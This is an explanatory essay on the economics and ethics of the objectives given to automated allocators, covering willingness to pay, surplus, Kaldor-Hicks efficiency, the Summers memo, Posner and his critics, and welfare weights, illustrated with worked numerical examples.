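# Economic Rationality and Humanitarian Values in Automated Decision-Making

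## What an automated allocator maximises, and how a harm can count as a gain

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make choices that people would otherwise make. Hospitals, insurers, warehouses, online marketplaces and aid agencies use it to help decide who gets treatment, work, goods or food. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, while many others optimise. Their designers choose a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, called the *objective function*, and a procedure called the *optimiser* searches the available options for the one that scores best. An optimiser can be anything from a staff-scheduling program to an AI agent running a shop.

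Sometimes the best-scoring option injures people or leaves them without something they badly need. This can happen even when the data are accurate, the code works and the designer means well, because the option may indeed score best under the chosen objective. Economists and lawyers encountered this problem well before it arose in software, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

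### One dose, two bids

Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug and two patients who want it. Patient A will recover anyway, but the dose would spare her a week in bed, and she offers $5,000. Patient B has an 80 per cent chance of dying without the dose and a 10 per cent chance with it. He offers $300, which is all he has. The clinic's program maximises the accepted bid, so it scores A at 5,000 and B at 300, and A gets the drug. If the objective were instead to maximise expected deaths avoided, the same program would score A at 0 and B at 0.7, and B would get the drug.

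The bids measure *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up to get something. That depends on both how much they want it and how much money they have. B bid $300 despite wanting the thing desperately, because B has almost no money. From the figure alone, nobody could tell whether B lacked money or just didn't want it much.

Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar, brought the economic analysis of law to the attention of legal academics generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Philosophy*. His textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*, contains a starker case. Pituitary extract, which makes children grow, is scarce and expensive. A poor family cannot afford it for a child who will be a dwarf without it, while a rich family wants it to add a few inches to a child who will reach normal height anyway. Posner accepts that if willingness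 to pay is the measure of value, the extract is worth more to the rich family and goes to them. He also grants that it would bring more happiness to the poor family. He did not regard the example as a refutation and continued to defend wealth maximisation as a guide for law.

*Willingness to Pay*, by Bar-Gill, gives the usual reason why policymakers who care about happiness or health use bids. They cannot directly observe how much good a thing does a person, but people reveal in markets and surveys what they would pay for it, so policymakers use that amount as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in. Bar-Gill reads much of the criticism of willingness to pay as saying that it is a bad proxy, an objection that gains force as wealth becomes more unequal. Economists have long recognised why, and Sunstein (2007) explains it in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor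 person than to a wealthy one, so A may be giving up very little when she gives up $5,000.

### Profit, surplus and throughput

People often say that a commercial system "maximises value" or "maximises efficiency", but either phrase can refer to any of several objectives. *Profit* is what the supplier takes in minus what it spends. *Surplus* is the total amount people would pay for what they get, minus what it costs to supply, regardless of who keeps the difference. *Throughput* is the volume handled per unit of time or resources, such as parcels per hour, claims closed per day or patients discharged per bed.

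These can lead to different choices. In this example, which uses invented figures, a clinic has one treatment room, one free day and four ways to fill it.

| Use of the day | Patients | Total willingness to pay | Fees received | Cost | Profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cosmetic operation | 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Four hernia repairs, at a fee the state caps | 4 | $16,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
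| Twenty routine check-ups | 20 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Two infected wounds, patients nearly penniless | 2 | $100 | $100 | $400 | −$300 | −$300 |

An optimiser set to maximise profit books the cosmetic operation. If it maximises surplus, it books the hernia repairs, because the four patients value them at $4,000 each but pay $1,500, and surplus includes the combined $10,000 difference. If it maximises throughput, it books the check-ups. The patients with infected wounds rank last on profit and surplus and third on throughput, although they may be the only ones on the list whose lives are at risk.

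Of the three objectives, surplus has the best claim to measure what people gain from an arrangement, and economists adopted it partly because spending is such a poor guide. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, retell the standard example: buyers may spend more in total on diamonds than on water, so a measure based on expenditure ranks diamonds above something nobody can live without. Surplus partly corrects this by also counting what buyers would have paid for each unit beyond what they did pay. Moving from profit to surplus therefore includes more people's gains, but surplus still counts only what people have the money to pay, which is why the two penniless patients drop to the bottom of the table.

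### Gains that could pay for losses, and need not

So far the harm has come from withholding something. An optimiser can also rank taking something away from people as an improvement, and explaining why requires two definitions.

A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly anyone objects to such changes, but they are rare. Glick and Lozada point out that a court can never rely on this criterion, because an American lawsuit needs an injured party and ends with a winner and a loser. In the late 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looser tests that can rank changes that make some people worse off. A change passes Kaldor's test if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. A change fails Hicks's test if the losers could pay the gainers enough to give it up and still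 be better off than if it went through. Neither test requires anyone to actually pay. In its common, simplified sense, *Kaldor-Hicks efficiency* means passing Kaldor's test.

A hypothetical chemical plant would gain $1 million a year by discharging waste into a river. The villagers downstream would accept no less than $600,000 a year to put up with the foul water. The discharge passes Kaldor's test because the plant could pay them that amount and keep $400,000. If it does pay, the discharge is also a Pareto improvement. If it pays nothing, the villagers are $600,000 worse off by their own reckoning, but the discharge still passes the test and the net gain is still $400,000.

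Hicks's test gives the villagers no better protection. They would have to offer the plant $1 million a year to stop, and they might raise $50,000. Suppose they hated the discharge so much that they would refuse anything under $3 million in compensation. The discharge would now fail Kaldor's test but still pass Hicks's, because the villagers could not raise any more money than before. People's income limits what they can offer to keep clean water, but not what they would demand for giving it up.

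An optimiser that maximises surplus applies this reasoning automatically. Compensation would move money from the plant to the village and leave the total unchanged. If making the payment costs anything, in staff time or bank fees, the plan without compensation scores slightly higher. A designer who wants the villagers paid must therefore write that into the objective or impose it as a separate rule.

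Glick and Lozada take the criticism much further. They argue that in an economy where people only exchange existing goods, and where some trade could still make everyone better off, any theft passes the Kaldor test provided the thief throws nothing away. The goods all still exist, so someone could redistribute them to leave both thief and victim better off than before the theft. Even enslavement would pass if it raised the output of one good and lowered the output of none. Both results depend on a formal version of the test that compares whole distributions of goods, and an analyst adding up money gains and losses would usually score a theft at about zero. Glick and Lozada are also open opponents of the law-and-economics movement. Even with these qualifications, a change can pass the test because redistribution could make everyone better off, whether or not anyone ever compensates the victim.

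### The Summers memo

The best-known example of this reasoning is a World Bank memo dated 12 December 1991 and signed by Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist. Lant Pritchett, an economist on his staff, wrote it as a comment on a draft Bank report about trade. One passage asked whether the Bank should encourage more dirty industries to move to the least developed countries, and gave three reasons why it should.

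The memo's first argument, in the text that Left Business Observer reprinted, is based on measuring the cost of health-damaging pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death. Those earnings are smallest where wages are lowest, so by this reasoning a given amount of pollution costs least in the country with the lowest wages and ought to go there. The memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste in such a country "impeccable".

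A hypothetical example shows how strongly the first premise affects the result. Suppose a waste site takes five years of working life from each of 100 people nearby. The lost earnings total $20 million in a country where people earn $40,000 a year, and $500,000 where they earn $1,000. If shipping the waste from the richer country to the poorer one costs $2 million, moving it produces a net gain of $17.5 million. There would still be a gain if the waste harmed many times more people at its new site. The Nation's *Harvard’s ‘Fitting Choice’* pointed out that, by this reasoning, five years off the life of a well-paid American outweigh the premature death of a worker in a low-wage country. In this example, the five American years are valued at $200,000 and an entire forty-year working life in the poor country at $40,000.

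If every lost year of life has the same value, whatever that value is, relocation saves nothing and adds $2 million in freight costs, because people lose 500 years in either country. Only the valuation has changed, while the waste, the illness and the arithmetic are the same.

The memo's other two reasons are more mixed. One was that the first units of pollution do less damage than later ones, so thinly populated African countries were "vastly underpolluted". This could be partly true even if every life counted equally, since waste in an empty place reaches fewer people. The other was that demand for a clean environment rises steeply with income. That reason again relies on willingness to pay and treats a poor country's low bid as a low cost. The memo added that a substance that slightly raises the risk of prostate cancer matters less in a country where many children die before the age of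 five, which is partly a claim about how many cases would occur.

The memo described all this as trade, which implies that somebody is paid. But the first reason compares only costs and does not depend on anyone being paid. Any payment might well go to a government or a landowner rather than to the people breathing the fumes.

Both men have said the passage was sarcastic. Within weeks of the leak, Summers told The Harvard Crimson that he had ironically taken the position of "hard-core economists" and did not favour valuing a life by the person's future earnings. According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Pritchett called the passage an "ironic aside" in a seven-page memo. The draft report had claimed that free trade would necessarily benefit the environment in developing countries. Pritchett doubted the data, and replied that if dumping on the poor raised welfare in conventional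 economic terms, the Bank should endorse it. He also said that someone had later joined the heading to the offending sentences and cut the context, which he called a "deliberate fraud and forgery". The Nation's *Larry Summers's Ghosts* questioned whether Summers would have taken the blame for a forgery for so long.

Summers rejected the premise that earnings measure the worth of a life. He did not say that the conclusion fails to follow from it, and it does follow. This matters more here than the quarrel over authorship and tone. The joke depends on readers finding the conclusion monstrous and going back to look for the faulty premise. An optimiser whose objective values health by forgone earnings would reach the same conclusion and recommend acting on it, without questioning the premise.

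The premise has precedent in law. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein observe in *Dollars and Death* that tort law in most American states sets damages for a death largely by lost income. US regulators instead use a fixed value of a statistical life, a standard sum for reducing the risk of death that ignores the income of the people at risk. The textbook method, set out in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, lies somewhere between the two and defines the benefit of a safety programme as the total that everyone affected would pay for it. Public bodies do not apply any one method consistently. Bar-Gill notes that the US Department of Transportation values an hour saved more highly for air and high-speed rail passengers than for bus passengers, expressly because air and high-speed rail passengers are richer, even though federal agencies use a uniform figure for mortality risk. A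 designer who needs a number for harm to health can therefore find respectable precedents that would rank the same two acts in opposite orders.

### Humanitarian values, and four positions

On 19 December 1991, one week after the date on the memo, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 46/182, which says that humanitarian assistance must follow the principles of humanity, neutrality and impartiality. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement had adopted the same three, among others, in 1965. Neutrality means not taking sides in conflicts, while the other two bear directly on allocation. *Humanity* is the commitment to prevent and relieve human suffering wherever it occurs. *Impartiality* requires aid on the basis of need alone, with the most urgent cases first and no discrimination by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion. In institutional practice, "humanitarian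 values" means these principles together with the idea that every person's life counts equally.

Impartiality mainly restricts the reasons an allocator may use. The allocator may not consider the size of a bid, a patient's wage or the margin on a sale. Patient B therefore gets the dose, the poor family's child gets the extract, and low wages near a proposed dump are not a reason to put it there. The principles still leave many hard questions open. An agency that has food for a thousand people but three thousand to feed still has to rank them, and its measure of need will itself be a proxy that can be wrong.

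There are four main positions on what to do when an optimiser's best option conflicts with humanitarian values. The first is to follow prices and profit anyway, because they produce the most to share, and to help the poor through taxes and transfers. The second is to keep the optimiser but change its objective, for example by multiplying gains to poor people by a larger *welfare weight* before adding up everyone's gains. The third is to forbid certain trades with *side constraints*, which are limits that no gain on the objective can override. The fourth is to leave such decisions to people who are accountable for them.

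## The case for following prices and profit

Defenders of this position mostly argue for a division of labour between firms and governments. They claim that a society will have more food, medicine and housing to share if the people who run firms respond to prices and seek profit, and if governments deal with pollution and poverty by other means. Few of them think that money measures what people deserve or how badly they need something. The four main arguments depend on one another, because each leaves a gap that another has to fill.

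### Prices as a source of knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He conceded that if one mind knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, finding the best use for those resources would be a matter of logic. But nobody ever has all those facts. Many of them concern a particular time and place: a cargo ship is about to sail half empty, a machine stands idle, a worker has a skill that her job does not use. People on the spot know such things, but the details are lost when a statistical office adds them up into totals.

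Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it and look for substitutes, which pushes up the prices of the substitutes. Hardly any of the manufacturers know what happened, and they don't need to. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

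An optimiser that reads prices can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. When the price of a plastic rises, a hospital's purchasing program can buy less of it without any data on the factory fire that made it scarce. In Hayek's view, more data would not make prices unnecessary, because people can use much of what they know about their particular time and place only if they make the decisions that depend on it. This argument is somewhat weaker now that companies record far more of these local details than any statistical office could in 1945. But it is still hard to find out what people would give up for something without letting them choose.

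Hayek's argument has a gap because it treats the more profitable use of a resource as the more urgent one. He describes the tin as "more profitably employed elsewhere", and in the next sentence he calls the new use a "more urgent need". The difference may not matter much between two manufacturers, but when the two patients bid for one dose, selling to one was more profitable while the other's need was more urgent. Knowing how often profit and urgency coincide requires evidence that the tin example doesn't provide.

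### The first welfare theorem

Hayek's argument explains how prices coordinate people, but it doesn't show how good the result is. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu addressed that question in the 1950s, when they proved the modern form of the *first welfare theorem*. The theorem applies when no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, everyone knows what is on offer and what it will do for them, and no trade has effects on outsiders that its price doesn't reflect. Under those conditions, the market settles at an outcome that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible.

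To prove this, suppose a rearrangement would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Her new goods must cost more than she can afford at current prices, or she would already have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have bought those goods, been just as happy, and had money left for something extra. In total, the new arrangement costs more than everybody's combined income. But those incomes, which include profits, add up to the value of everything the economy has and makes. Firms have already chosen the production plans worth most at these prices, so the rearrangement is impossible.

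Profit-seeking is one of the proof's premises. If the program that runs a factory pursued another goal, it might not choose the most valuable production plan available, and the proof would fail. A designer therefore has a reason to choose profit as the objective, provided the other premises also hold. They fail for the chemical plant that discharges waste into a river, because no price includes the villagers' losses. They also fail when a patient cannot judge a treatment or a seller has no competitors.

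Even if every premise holds, Pareto optimality is a low standard. Ng (2016), in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, imagines two people and a fixed stock of one good. Giving it all to one of them is Pareto optimal, even if the other starves. Ng thinks an arrangement that feeds both but wastes some of the stock may well be better, though it is not Pareto optimal. Economists usually answer with a second theorem. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a government can reach any Pareto optimal outcome, including a fairly equal one, by moving wealth between people at the start and then leaving markets alone. The public must therefore still deal with the harms that prices leave out and decide how much wealth each person starts with.

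### Profit within public rules

The American economist Milton Friedman separated those tasks from the work of firms in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970). A corporate manager works for the shareholders. If she spends their money on social aims beyond what the law requires, Friedman argued, she is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, and nobody elected her to do either. Her job is to seek profit within the basic rules of society, which he took to include law and ethical custom.

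Under this division of labour, legislators would charge the plant $600,000 a year for discharging into the river, the amount the villagers would need as compensation. If discharging is worth $1 million to the plant, the manager pays the charge, and if it is worth $500,000, she stops. She does not have to estimate what clean water means to anyone, and voters who think the charge is too low know to blame the legislators.

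This argument may apply even more strongly to software than to managers. An engineer who writes welfare weights into an allocation program decides how much one person's gain counts against another's, perhaps for millions of people and with no public vote. A profit objective with published limits leaves fewer such choices to the company.

Friedman's condition that managers follow ethical custom is harder to apply to a program. A human manager who learns that an unregulated chemical is poisoning children may stop using it long before a regulator acts, because she would be ashamed not to. A program has only the objective and limits its designers gave it, plus whatever its training happened to instil. "Maximise profit, subject to the law" is therefore a looser instruction than Friedman's, and the difference matters most where the law does not yet cover a harm.

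### Why redistribution belongs in taxes

That leaves the question of how wealth is distributed to begin with. *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* (2000), by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, addresses legal scholars who wanted courts to help the poor by adjusting ordinary legal rules. In one example, rich people's yachts collide with poor people's fishing boats, and courts must decide whether to make the yacht owners pay more than the harm they cause. One argument for doing so is that income tax discourages work, so governments redistribute less than they would like, and courts could make up some of the difference.

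The two had already answered this in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). A legal rule that takes an extra 1 per cent of rich people's income discourages work exactly as much as an extra 1 per cent income tax, because it reduces the reward for working by the same amount. Unlike the tax, the rule also leads yacht owners facing inflated damages to spend more on precautions than those precautions are worth. Lawyers call this the *double-distortion* argument.

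In a worked example from their 1994 article, Kaplow and Shavell suppose that accidents cost each person $1,000 a year under an efficient rule, counting precautions, injuries and damages. A redistributive rule changes this to $500 for people with no income and $2,000 for people who earn $100,000, rising steadily in between. Earnings above $10,000 are taxed at 20 per cent, and people who earn less than that receive 20 per cent of the shortfall. Kaplow and Shavell then bring back the efficient rule and make the tax steeper, with a rate of 21.5 per cent, so that each person's combined tax and accident costs stay the same.

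| Income | Accident costs, redistributive rule | Old tax | Total | Accident costs, efficient rule | New tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | −$2,000 | −$1,500 | $1,000 | −$2,500 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 | $8,000 | $9,250 | $1,000 | $8,250 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |

The totals match at every income, so nobody has a reason to work more or less than before. If incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the government collects $8,250 per person instead of $8,000. The extra $250 was wasted on badly judged precautions under the redistributive rule. The government can return this money, leaving everyone better off, including the poorest.

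The argument applies well beyond courts. Kaplow and Shavell point out that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made essentially the same case in 1979 against distributive weights in cost-benefit analysis. Ng applies it to parking. If a city gives its best spaces to whoever arrives first instead of selling them, a high salary buys a little less, so the reward for earning it falls, much as it would under a higher tax rate. By the same logic, a clinic that ignores patients' bids in effect adds a small tax on income.

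How much that hidden tax discourages work depends on whether people notice it. Kaplow and Shavell concede that this is an empirical question and see no compelling reason why people would underestimate the tax rather than overestimate it. That is plausible for something as visible as the price of a yacht, but hardly anyone chooses their working hours with a clinic's allocation rule in mind. People probably underestimate the tax when it comes from obscure rules about rare events, in which case redistributing through those rules would discourage work less than redistributing the same amount through tax.

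Chris Sanchirico, another legal scholar, objected that people vary in how good they are at avoiding accidents. He argued that this justifies adjusting legal rules in favour of the less well-off, even under the best possible income tax. Kaplow and Shavell accept the logic but deny that the adjustment generally favours the poor. If the people who are worst at avoiding accidents are mostly yacht owners, it would favour the rich. They add that officials need such indirect methods only for disadvantages they cannot observe. Officials can help a blind person directly, for example through lower taxes. Illness is often observable too, but the most direct help for a sick person may be the treatment itself, so the decision about whether to help would still be made in the clinic.

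### Posner on wealth and consent

Kaplow and Shavell treat efficiency in legal rules as a means and leave the distribution of income to the tax system. Richard Posner at first went further and defended wealth maximisation as an ethical principle in its own right. He argued, in part, that people consent to a loss if they were compensated for the risk in advance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because the chance of winning was her compensation. Suppose a new liability rule would deny damages to a few accident victims but cut every driver's insurance premium by $50. If all drivers faced the same risk, they would choose this rule before any accident, so in a sense even those who later became victims agreed to it.

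The ticket buyer consented by buying a ticket, but the drivers' consent is a guess about what they would have chosen. That guess is reasonable when everyone faces similar odds, but the villagers downstream never had a chance of owning the plant. Ng objects that many people who lose under wealth maximisation have not consented to anything comparable. One way to make the odds equal is to ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or sick. The philosopher John Rawls called this the *original position*. Posner rejected it, partly because it "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive".

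The consent argument leaves out people who cannot earn a minimum living. Posner accepted that they have no say in how resources are used unless someone with wealth happens to care about them. He admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but said that no major ethical system offered a way out. The economist Peter Hammond reviewed Posner's book in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization* (1982) and replied that utilitarianism does offer one, as do most theories built on an original position.

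In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned whether wealth is worth anything in itself. He imagined that Derek, who is poor and sick, owns a book that is one of his few comforts. Derek would sell it for $2, but only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance of reading it some day. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without any payment. Society's wealth has risen by $1, since the book now belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin did not think this was an improvement in any respect.

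Posner answered the worry about victims by arguing that people have rights in a system of wealth maximisation, and that anyone who wants to harm them must first pay whatever they demand. On that view, the tyrant would have to buy the book. But this protection comes from Derek's ownership of the book rather than from the extra dollar. An optimiser that can reassign goods and scores only their total value would still take the book.

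Posner tried to derive the rights themselves from wealth, by giving each right to whoever would value it most. Dworkin objected that this is circular, because what people can pay depends on the rights they already have. He gave the example of Agatha, a slave. She has nothing with which to buy her freedom, but if she were already free, she might refuse any sum to give it up. Posner replied that if Agatha would produce more as a free woman, she would buy her freedom, so the law may as well make her free from the start and save the cost of the transaction. Dworkin called it "grotesque" to make the moral value of slavery depend on transaction costs. Hammond agreed, and added that Posner's reply fails on its own terms, because Agatha may never earn enough to buy her freedom if she wants it partly to rest.

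Hammond's other main objection was that wealth maximisation can contradict itself. Ng gives a simple example, adapted here to rice and cloth. There are 100 units of each. To Jo, a unit of rice is worth two of cloth, while to Kim, a unit of cloth is worth two of rice. If Jo owns everything, society's wealth is 150 measured in rice and 300 measured in cloth. If Kim owns everything, it is 300 in rice and 150 in cloth. Moving all the goods from Jo to Kim therefore doubles wealth measured in rice and halves it measured in cloth. Posner thought critics exaggerated such problems, since most legal changes barely affect prices, but Hammond wanted evidence for that. Ng largely sides with Posner on small decisions, and the problem probably doesn't matter for a program that buys office supplies. It might matter for one that sets rents across a whole city.

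*The Value of Wealth* (Posner 1980), a reply to Dworkin and another critic, still defended wealth maximisation as "an ethically attractive guide to social policy". But Posner did not always follow it. Hammond noticed that he thought racial discrimination might well be efficient, yet supported laws against it because of how it distributed costs. By the mid-1980s, according to Ng, Posner regarded wealth maximisation as an incomplete guide that judges should use alongside other considerations. He also came to believe that courts should pursue efficiency and legislatures should deal with distribution. Ng would keep wealth only as a means to welfare, treating a dollar as a dollar in particular decisions, whoever gains or loses it, and redistributing through general policy. That is very close to Kaplow and Shavell's view and much easier to defend than Posner's original one.

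### What the position asks of an automated allocator

Under this view, the clinic's program should go on selling the dose to the highest bidder, without welfare weights or a measure of need. If the public wanted Patient B to live, it should have given him money or insurance beforehand, and anything over $4,700 would have let him outbid Patient A. Giving cash is also morally attractive because B could decide for himself whether to buy the drug or leave the money to his children.

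But somebody has to make the payment. Suppose that in Kaplow and Shavell's example the legislature restores the efficient rule but leaves the tax unchanged. People with no income lose $500 each and people earning $100,000 gain $1,000 each. The average gain is still $250, but as with the river discharge, nobody compensates the losers. Kaplow and Shavell are right that their argument does not need a perfect tax system, since whatever the existing tax, some combination of the efficient rule and a new tax would beat the redistributive rule. But the argument supports the combination, and the designer of an allocator controls only the rule. To the objection that politics may keep taxes from redistributing enough, they respond that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing. They do not address what courts in a democracy ought to do about it.

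An income tax also compensates people according to their income, while an allocator's decisions often depend on other factors. Even if the government repaid low earners as a group for everything they lose when clinics sell to the highest bidder, the healthy majority would gain slightly and Patient B would still die. Ng acknowledges a version of this problem. He accepts that some people may lose because people with the same income differ, and notes that the winners in their income group could compensate them. This is Kaldor's test applied within an income group, and no later payment could compensate B.

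The position relies just as heavily on law. The rules must cover the harm, and the optimiser must treat them as limits. Suppose an illegal discharge would save a plant $200,000, the fine is $1 million, and inspectors catch one discharge in ten. The expected fine is $100,000, so a program that treats the fine as an ordinary cost will break the law. Friedman expected managers to stay within the rules even when breaking them would be profitable.

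Most taxes and laws also apply only within national borders. When the waste site moved abroad, the rich country gained and the poor one lost. Kaplow and Shavell's remedy would require a government that could tax the people who gained and pay the people who live near the new site, and no such government exists. Hammond complained that Posner dealt with the conflict between a nation's wealth and the world's in an evasive footnote about trade restrictions.

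## The case for giving the optimiser a different objective

People who hold this view would keep the optimiser but change what it maximises. They think a program that compares thousands of options and picks the best one can be as useful in a hospital or a food bank as in a shop. They object to money bids because these give some people's well-being more influence than others'.

### The weights inside a market

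In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market, under conditions much like those of the first welfare theorem, maximises a weighted sum of everyone's *utility*, a measure of how well off a person is. Each person's weight is the inverse of their *marginal utility of money*, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

To see why, call a person's marginal utility of money λ. Sensible shoppers spend so that the last dollar brings the same utility on every good they buy. The last unit of a good with price p therefore brings its owner a utility of λ × p. Now imagine a planner who multiplies each person's utility by 1/λ and adds up the results. That last unit contributes (1/λ) × λ × p, which is just p, whoever has it. The planner cannot raise the total by moving a unit from one person to another, and so leaves the market's allocation alone. (This assumes that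 each further unit of a good brings a person less utility than the one before.)

Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10 per cent raise benefits everyone equally. An extra dollar then adds utility equal to 1 divided by income, and a person's weight equals their income. Someone with $100,000 a year therefore counts ten times as much as someone with $10,000.

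If Ruth has $100,000 and Sam has $10,000, a planner who weights them equally and can divide the money freely will give each $55,000. A planner who gives Ruth a weight of ten and Sam a weight of one will maximise 10 × ln(Ruth's income) + ln(Sam's income). The best split is then $100,000 for Ruth and $10,000 for Sam, which is what they started with.

A program that maximises surplus applies nearly the same weights. The most a person will pay for a small benefit is roughly the utility it brings divided by λ, so adding up bids weights each person's utility by 1/λ. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, discusses two economists who reviewed the use of such sums in criminal justice. They acknowledged that the method would move police from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones, but still recommended it as a main input to policy.

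It is fair to object that nobody gave the market an objective function. Buyers and sellers pursue their own ends, and an economist can work out the weights only after the market has settled. Similarly, water in connected tanks settles where its potential energy is lowest without aiming to do so. The figure of ten also assumes that Ruth and Sam would get the same utility from the same income, which we cannot confirm from market prices.

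The objection is much weaker against an automated allocator, because somebody chose its objective. The designer of the clinic's program set it to maximise bids and could have set it to maximise something else. Designers who know which weights that objective implies, and keep it, are choosing those weights too.

### Choosing the weights openly

A *social welfare function* is a formula that scores every possible outcome by how well off each person is in it. The usual form multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results. Analysts mostly have figures in dollars, so in practice they apply welfare weights to money gains.

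The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both tried to derive the right formula from what people would choose in the original position, without knowing their own place in society. As Manski recounts, Harsanyi thought they would treat every place as equally likely and maximise the plain sum of utilities, which is the *utilitarian* rule. Rawls thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Many people hold a view in between, *prioritarianism*, on which a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone badly off, but other people's gains still count.

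These views can lead to different decisions. Suppose a city has one extra bus, which is free to ride, and three routes that could use it, each with 100 riders. Assuming logarithmic utility, the utilitarian weight is $40,000 divided by a rider's income. The priority weight is the square of the utilitarian weight.

| Route | Income of each rider | Would pay, per rider | Total, equal weight per dollar | Total, utilitarian weights | Total, priority weights |
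|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | $100,000 | $900 | 90,000 | 36,000 | 14,400 |
| Centre | $40,000 | $600 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Docks | $10,000 | $120 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 192,000 |

If every dollar counts equally, the bus goes to the Hill. With utilitarian weights, it goes to the Centre, whose riders would give up 1.5 per cent of their income for it, compared with 1.2 per cent at the Docks and 0.9 per cent on the Hill. With priority weights, it goes to the Docks, as it would under Rawls's rule if nobody in the city were poorer than the Docks riders. Defenders of prices would send it to the Hill and help the Docks through taxes and transfers, but a bus scheduler cannot make those transfers.

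### How much a bid reveals

Bar-Gill estimates how badly bids can mislead officials when general taxes pay for a policy. He imagines officials choosing between two equally costly policies, one that helps a richer person and one that helps a poorer person, by picking whichever attracts the higher bid. He then calculates how many times more utility the poorer person's policy could have produced and still been rejected. He assumes that everyone gets the same utility from the same wealth, and that this utility rises with the logarithm of wealth at a rate consistent with happiness surveys.

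Americans at the 60th percentile of wealth had about $170,000 in the 2016 data he uses, and those at the 40th percentile had about $50,000. The poorer person's policy could produce 3.4 times as much utility for a small benefit, or almost 17 times as much for the largest benefit he considers, and still lose to the richer person's. For people at the 70th and 30th percentiles, who had about $280,000 and $19,000, the multiple ranges from 14 to 200. It rises with the size of the benefit because a poor person's bid levels off as it approaches their total wealth.

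These are upper limits, and the better policy will often attract the higher bids anyway. Net worth also makes some people look poorer than they are, such as a newly qualified doctor with student debt. Bar-Gill notes that the wealth figure should include future wealth, and he does not insist on the logarithm. Still, the general pattern would hold under any plausible curve, because people can bid only the money they can get.

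He also calculates how to correct the poorer person's bid. To estimate what someone with wealth halfway between the two would pay for the same benefit, officials would multiply the bid by 2.2 to 2.6 in the first comparison and by 7.9 to 24.6 in the second. The right multiplier depends on the size of the benefit, which an analyst can estimate from a bid that leaves the person with plenty of money. If people bid everything they have, the analyst can infer only a minimum size.

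Patient B offered his last $300 for the dose that would probably save his life, and Patient A bid $5,000. If A earns ten times as much as B and the designer multiplies his bid by ten to compensate, he scores 3,000 to her 5,000, and she still gets the drug. Income weights are a poor remedy when the stakes are this high. A designer who wants B to live has to measure the benefit in some other way, such as deaths avoided.

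For benefits that everyone wants, officials can also use the same value for every person, as US regulators already do for the risk of death. Bar-Gill recommends this where the people who benefit don't pay, as with free medicine, because a policy that saves 2,000 poor people then ranks above one that saves 1,000 rich people. He is more cautious where they do pay. If regulators require a car safety feature because it is worth its price to the average person, poor buyers may have to pay for it with money they need for rent. In his comparison of the 70th and 30th percentiles, the poorer person could pay up to 9.4 times what the feature is worth to him.

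Bar-Gill adds that if officials keep choosing the policies that rich people bid most for, the wealth gap may widen, making later bids an even worse measure of who benefits most.

### Training a program on welfare

Many automated allocators rely on predictions about people rather than bids. They learn from past records to predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan, and an institution uses the predictions to decide who gets what. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that developers should judge these programs by the welfare they produce as well as their accuracy.

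Standard training searches for the model that makes correct predictions for as many people as possible. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that this is already a social welfare function, though a strange one. Each person's utility is 1 if the model is right about them and 0 if not, and everyone has the same weight. Their training objective is instead the average of w × u, where u is how much a person benefits from the decision that follows the prediction, and w is a weight that depends on the person's characteristics. Somebody acting for society has to choose w, and Rosenfeld and Xu accept that this is a value judgement.

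The main example is a school that can give some students extra help with an exam they must pass to graduate. The school trains a model on earlier students to predict who will pass if helped. Maximising accuracy ignores who gets the help and how much passing would matter to them. It also ignores that some chosen students won't turn up, and that others will learn to look like good candidates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one place is left and the probability that help would work is 0.8 for Carla and 0.6 for Dan. A school that ranks students by predicted success picks Carla. But Dan will lose an apprenticeship if he fails, and passing is worth three times as much to him as to Carla. With equal weights, the expected benefit is 0.8 for Carla and 1.8 for Dan, so Dan gets the place. If Dan has only a 40 per cent chance of attending and Carla is certain to attend, his expected benefit falls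 to 0.72 and Carla gets the place.

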